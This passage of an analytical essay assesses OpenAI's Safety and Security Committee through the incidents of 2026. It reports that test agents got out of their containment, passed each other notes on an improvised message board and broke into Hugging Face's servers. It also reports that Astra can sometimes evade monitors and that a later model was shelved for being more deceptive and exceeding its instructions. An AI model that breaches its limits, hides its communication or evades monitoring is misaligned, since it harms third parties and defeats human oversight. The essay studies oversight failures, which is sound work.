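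This delay would have been an obvious case for the committee to take up, because a mistake would have been permanent. It also falls within the period that Kolter's testimony covered. It may be one of his two delays, one of the informal ones, or a decision that management made by itself. Altman presented it as the company's choice, as a chief executive probably would in any of the three cases.

The best-known delay of 2026 came after Kolter testified, so it can't be one of the two. In August OpenAI slowed its work on Astra after internal tests could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the decision to the Preparedness Framework's requirements. The committee may have been involved, but a slowdown required by the company's own rules would not show that the committee could impose one.

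The number of formal requests, two in almost twenty months of frequent model releases, is a poor measure of the committee's strictness. A lenient committee would rarely make formal requests, but a strict one might rarely need to, because engineers who expect it to object to weak safeguards have a reason to fix them before the review.

### No pushback

Kolter cited the absence of pushback as a point in the committee's favor, and it could be one. If managers know that the committee can halt a release, they gain nothing by arguing. They may also agree with the committee, since many people at OpenAI care about safety and nobody there wants to release a model that causes a disaster. In either case, the company does what the committee asks, as the attorneys general intended.

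The same record would result if the committee were lenient and asked for little. Its directors who sit on both boards might give management the benefit of the doubt whenever a delay looked expensive, and so request only inexpensive ones.

Kolter's testimony fits the lenient explanation slightly better than he may have intended. He described many delays, including informal ones. If several had been long and costly, some executive would probably have objected, even in a company that took the committee seriously. The lack of objections suggests that most of the delays were short or that management already wanted them. This inference is weak, because Kolter may have used "pushback" to mean outright resistance, not the ordinary arguments that precede a decision.

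Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, is in a position to find out which explanation is right. He wrote that his decision to join was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices".

Kolter's answer also covers only what happened after the committee made a request. If the directors on both boards had thought a delay too costly, they could have said so inside the committee, and the company might never have received a request to push back against.

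## What the safety incidents of 2026 show about the committee

In testimony on May 12, 2026, Kolter described the committee's power over releases. On the same day, according to a timeline OpenAI published later, an AI agent in training at the company left a note for other agents it wasn't supposed to be able to contact. By mid-July, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a committee that reviewed only releases would have had no reason to look at it.

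The year's events therefore bear on whether the committee is willing to delay a launch, whether it learns of problems in time and acts on what happens inside the company, and whether outsiders can tell if it does.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The tests ran with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data, while looking for material that would help them pass a test. Not For Private Gain counted about 700 agents that took part. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that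 the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. On-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
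- On July 4, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. Security staff fixed some weaknesses and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests within days.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20, a day after an internal security alert.

*OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. Reuters later reported an earlier sign in a story that CNA published as *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026). Researchers who reviewed the activity found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face since May.

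The decision to resume testing in July is the most revealing of these. The people in charge of the response didn't know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it more than a month earlier. OpenAI conceded in its August post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but its technical report, published the same day, used the softer "could have".

All of this counts against OpenAI's safety record. It counts against the committee only if the committee knew, or should have found out.

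### What reached the committee

OpenAI first publicly described the committee's role on July 21, the day it disclosed that its models were responsible for the incident. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls, which were slowing its research. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) on July 24 that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On July 28, OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

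This modestly supports Kolter's side. OpenAI involved the committee almost as soon as it traced the attack, and it briefed the members on measures that had real drawbacks.

But those statements all concern what happened after the attack. Not For Private Gain asked whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the agents, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered. In its August 26 post, OpenAI admitted that staff had been poor at escalating warnings, but it didn't mention the committee. The post's detailed timeline includes the day an agent left its first note, but it doesn't show when Kolter first heard about any of the notes.

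The committee probably didn't know about the message board. If word of it didn't reach the people handling the July outage, it is unlikely to have reached a group of part-time directors. That would mean the committee didn't ignore the warnings, but it would support the critics' argument that the committee depends on employees to report problems.

It would also complicate the committee's role in the investigation. A full review should establish why the committee hadn't heard sooner or, if it had, what it did. The committee was therefore overseeing an inquiry that touched on its own performance. Outsiders could have handled that part, but OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period is reasonable for studying how the agents behaved, but it leaves out the May sightings and the June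 27 decision, which matter more for judging oversight.

In September the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had received a more direct warning months before the attack. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article. Two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The reporters relied on messages they had seen and on employees who spoke anonymously.

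The Times reporters named executives as the recipients in that opening passage and didn't mention the committee, so the passage doesn't show that the committee received the warnings. If the executives kept the emails to themselves, the committee didn't ignore them, but Kolter's right to see the corporation's board papers didn't help him much. It would be much worse for Kolter if the committee did see the emails, because it would then have let the tests continue without the monitoring that the employees wanted.

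The executives' reported reason also matters because the memorandum's mission-only rule binds directors, but executives can still decide a safety question based on a launch schedule if it never reaches the directors. This report is the strongest support for the critics' structural argument to come out in 2026, although it is evidence about what executives did, not how the committee voted.

### Decisions about models that stay inside the company

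The committee's remit covers the development of models, so it doesn't have to wait for someone to report an incident before asking how OpenAI runs its tests.

OpenAI already had monitoring software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It used the software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI later found that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

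A committee overseeing safety practices could have asked in the spring which tests were running without monitoring, even if it didn't know about the message board. If it didn't ask, it shares the failure with the people who brief it, and if it did, the answer changed nothing in time. Hindsight makes the question look easier than it was, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that before the attack, OpenAI itself had stressed the importance of monitoring internal systems. This seems a fairer criticism of the committee than that it probably didn't know about the June 27 alert.

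After the attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted its large frontier run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also began writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

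No board committee can work at that speed, but OpenAI had weeks to decide whether to restart a large training run. The company has not said whether it sought the committee's approval for the restart. If it did, this would be the first public example of the committee's approval right applying to something other than a release.

The law doesn't fill the gap very well. California's AI safety law, SB 53, allows penalties when a developer breaks its own published safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law and with European rules. Not For Private Gain called it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and noted that it largely covers external deployment, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers internal deployment. Constantin added that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the research model that did most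 of the damage. These limits make the committee's authority over internal work more important.

### The release of Astra

On September 1, OpenAI announced that its next major model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement.

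The Preparedness Framework contains no safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical without updating the framework. The coalition Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI's protections were "being improvised at the moment of need", though it gave the company some credit for promising an update on August 18.

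OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen the safeguards, and it bases its case for the release on test results. In tests of whether the models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went after off-limits targets in 56% of trials when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

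Those are large improvements. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. Somebody had to decide whether better behavior made up for worse monitoring, and no standard written in advance constrained that decision. OpenAI was judging its own model against requirements it had just drawn up, so the committee's approval mattered more than usual.

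OpenAI didn't mention the committee in either the September 1 post or the safety overview. If the committee has the final say on releases, as TechCrunch reported in an article that Ammon News reprinted as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), it either approved Astra or chose not to stop it. It could have done so after demanding some of the delays, or after a single briefing. Neither document gives the committee's reasons or any conditions it set.

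The release therefore supports the critics mainly on transparency. It also counts slightly against the committee's judgment, because the committee could have told OpenAI to write the missing standard before rating the model. That would have been a small demand, but the committee apparently didn't insist on it.

A few weeks later, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will not release just anything it can sell.

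OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is much weaker evidence for the committee. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part and argued that a private company shouldn't be the one making it. The committee may have been involved, or Jain's team may have expected it to object. As with the two delays that Kolter described in court, it is hard to know who deserves the credit.

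### The dismissed researchers' letter

The October letter from Korbak and colleagues went to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep a promise Altman had made on September 12 to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They also asked the company to stop pursuing developments that make its frontier models harder to monitor. Finally, they wanted OpenAI to publicly reaffirm that employees can raise concerns and to explain how employees may work with outside safety groups.

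OpenAI said it dismissed the three because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Wang said the company objected to her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable and, according to the letter, followed the company's norms. OpenAI has not published enough detail to settle who is right.

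If anything, the letter is mild evidence in the committee's favor, because three people who knew OpenAI's safety work from the inside thought the committee was worth appealing to. They also wrote that Balesni had done his work "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", so directors evidently hear from some safety researchers directly and don't rely entirely on management's briefings.

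Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, which the committee was supposed to be overseeing. The committee therefore has a reason to examine the dismissals itself, because it needs to know whether investigators can speak freely to outside reviewers. It does not appear to have replied in public. Boards rarely comment on individual dismissals, and it may have answered privately, but it could have clarified the rules for working with outside groups without discussing the three researchers.

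### What outsiders can find out

Kolter still appears not to have spoken publicly about the incidents, and TechCrunch reported on September 9 that OpenAI had not responded to its request for his perspective. A director may stay quiet for ordinary reasons, including confidentiality and the risk of lawsuits, so his silence is weak evidence that the committee did nothing. But it leaves the public with only OpenAI's account of what the committee was doing.

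OpenAI has not always been forthcoming about its safety incidents. It confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry in September and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report on the attack, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar called the company's answers to earlier questions "insufficient" and objected that it had not released the logs. These complaints are about OpenAI, not the committee, but if the company is reluctant to disclose incidents, outsiders can hardly count on it to disclose what the committee did about them.

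California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI* (2026). This allegation differs from a claim that OpenAI broke the memorandum, and the state could prove the allegation without establishing anything about the committee. The case could matter a great deal to this dispute if it produces records of what the committee knew, just as Musk's lawsuit revealed the two formal delays.

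On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI also announced a program that brings outside evaluators into the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants. They will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The program meets much of the researchers' request for embedded auditors, though there is no sign that the committee was responsible for it.

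The program's protocols provide for on-site work, publication of findings, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and the committee offers the public nothing comparable. Specialists working inside OpenAI could also notice an unmonitored test that part-time directors would miss. But the evaluators' job is to assess, and the committee holds the formal power to halt a release. The evaluators are there at OpenAI's invitation, and the July investigation showed how much outsiders' findings depend on the period and the questions that the company lets them examine. They would strengthen the committee most if they could take a worrying result to Kolter without going through the managers whose work they had assessed.
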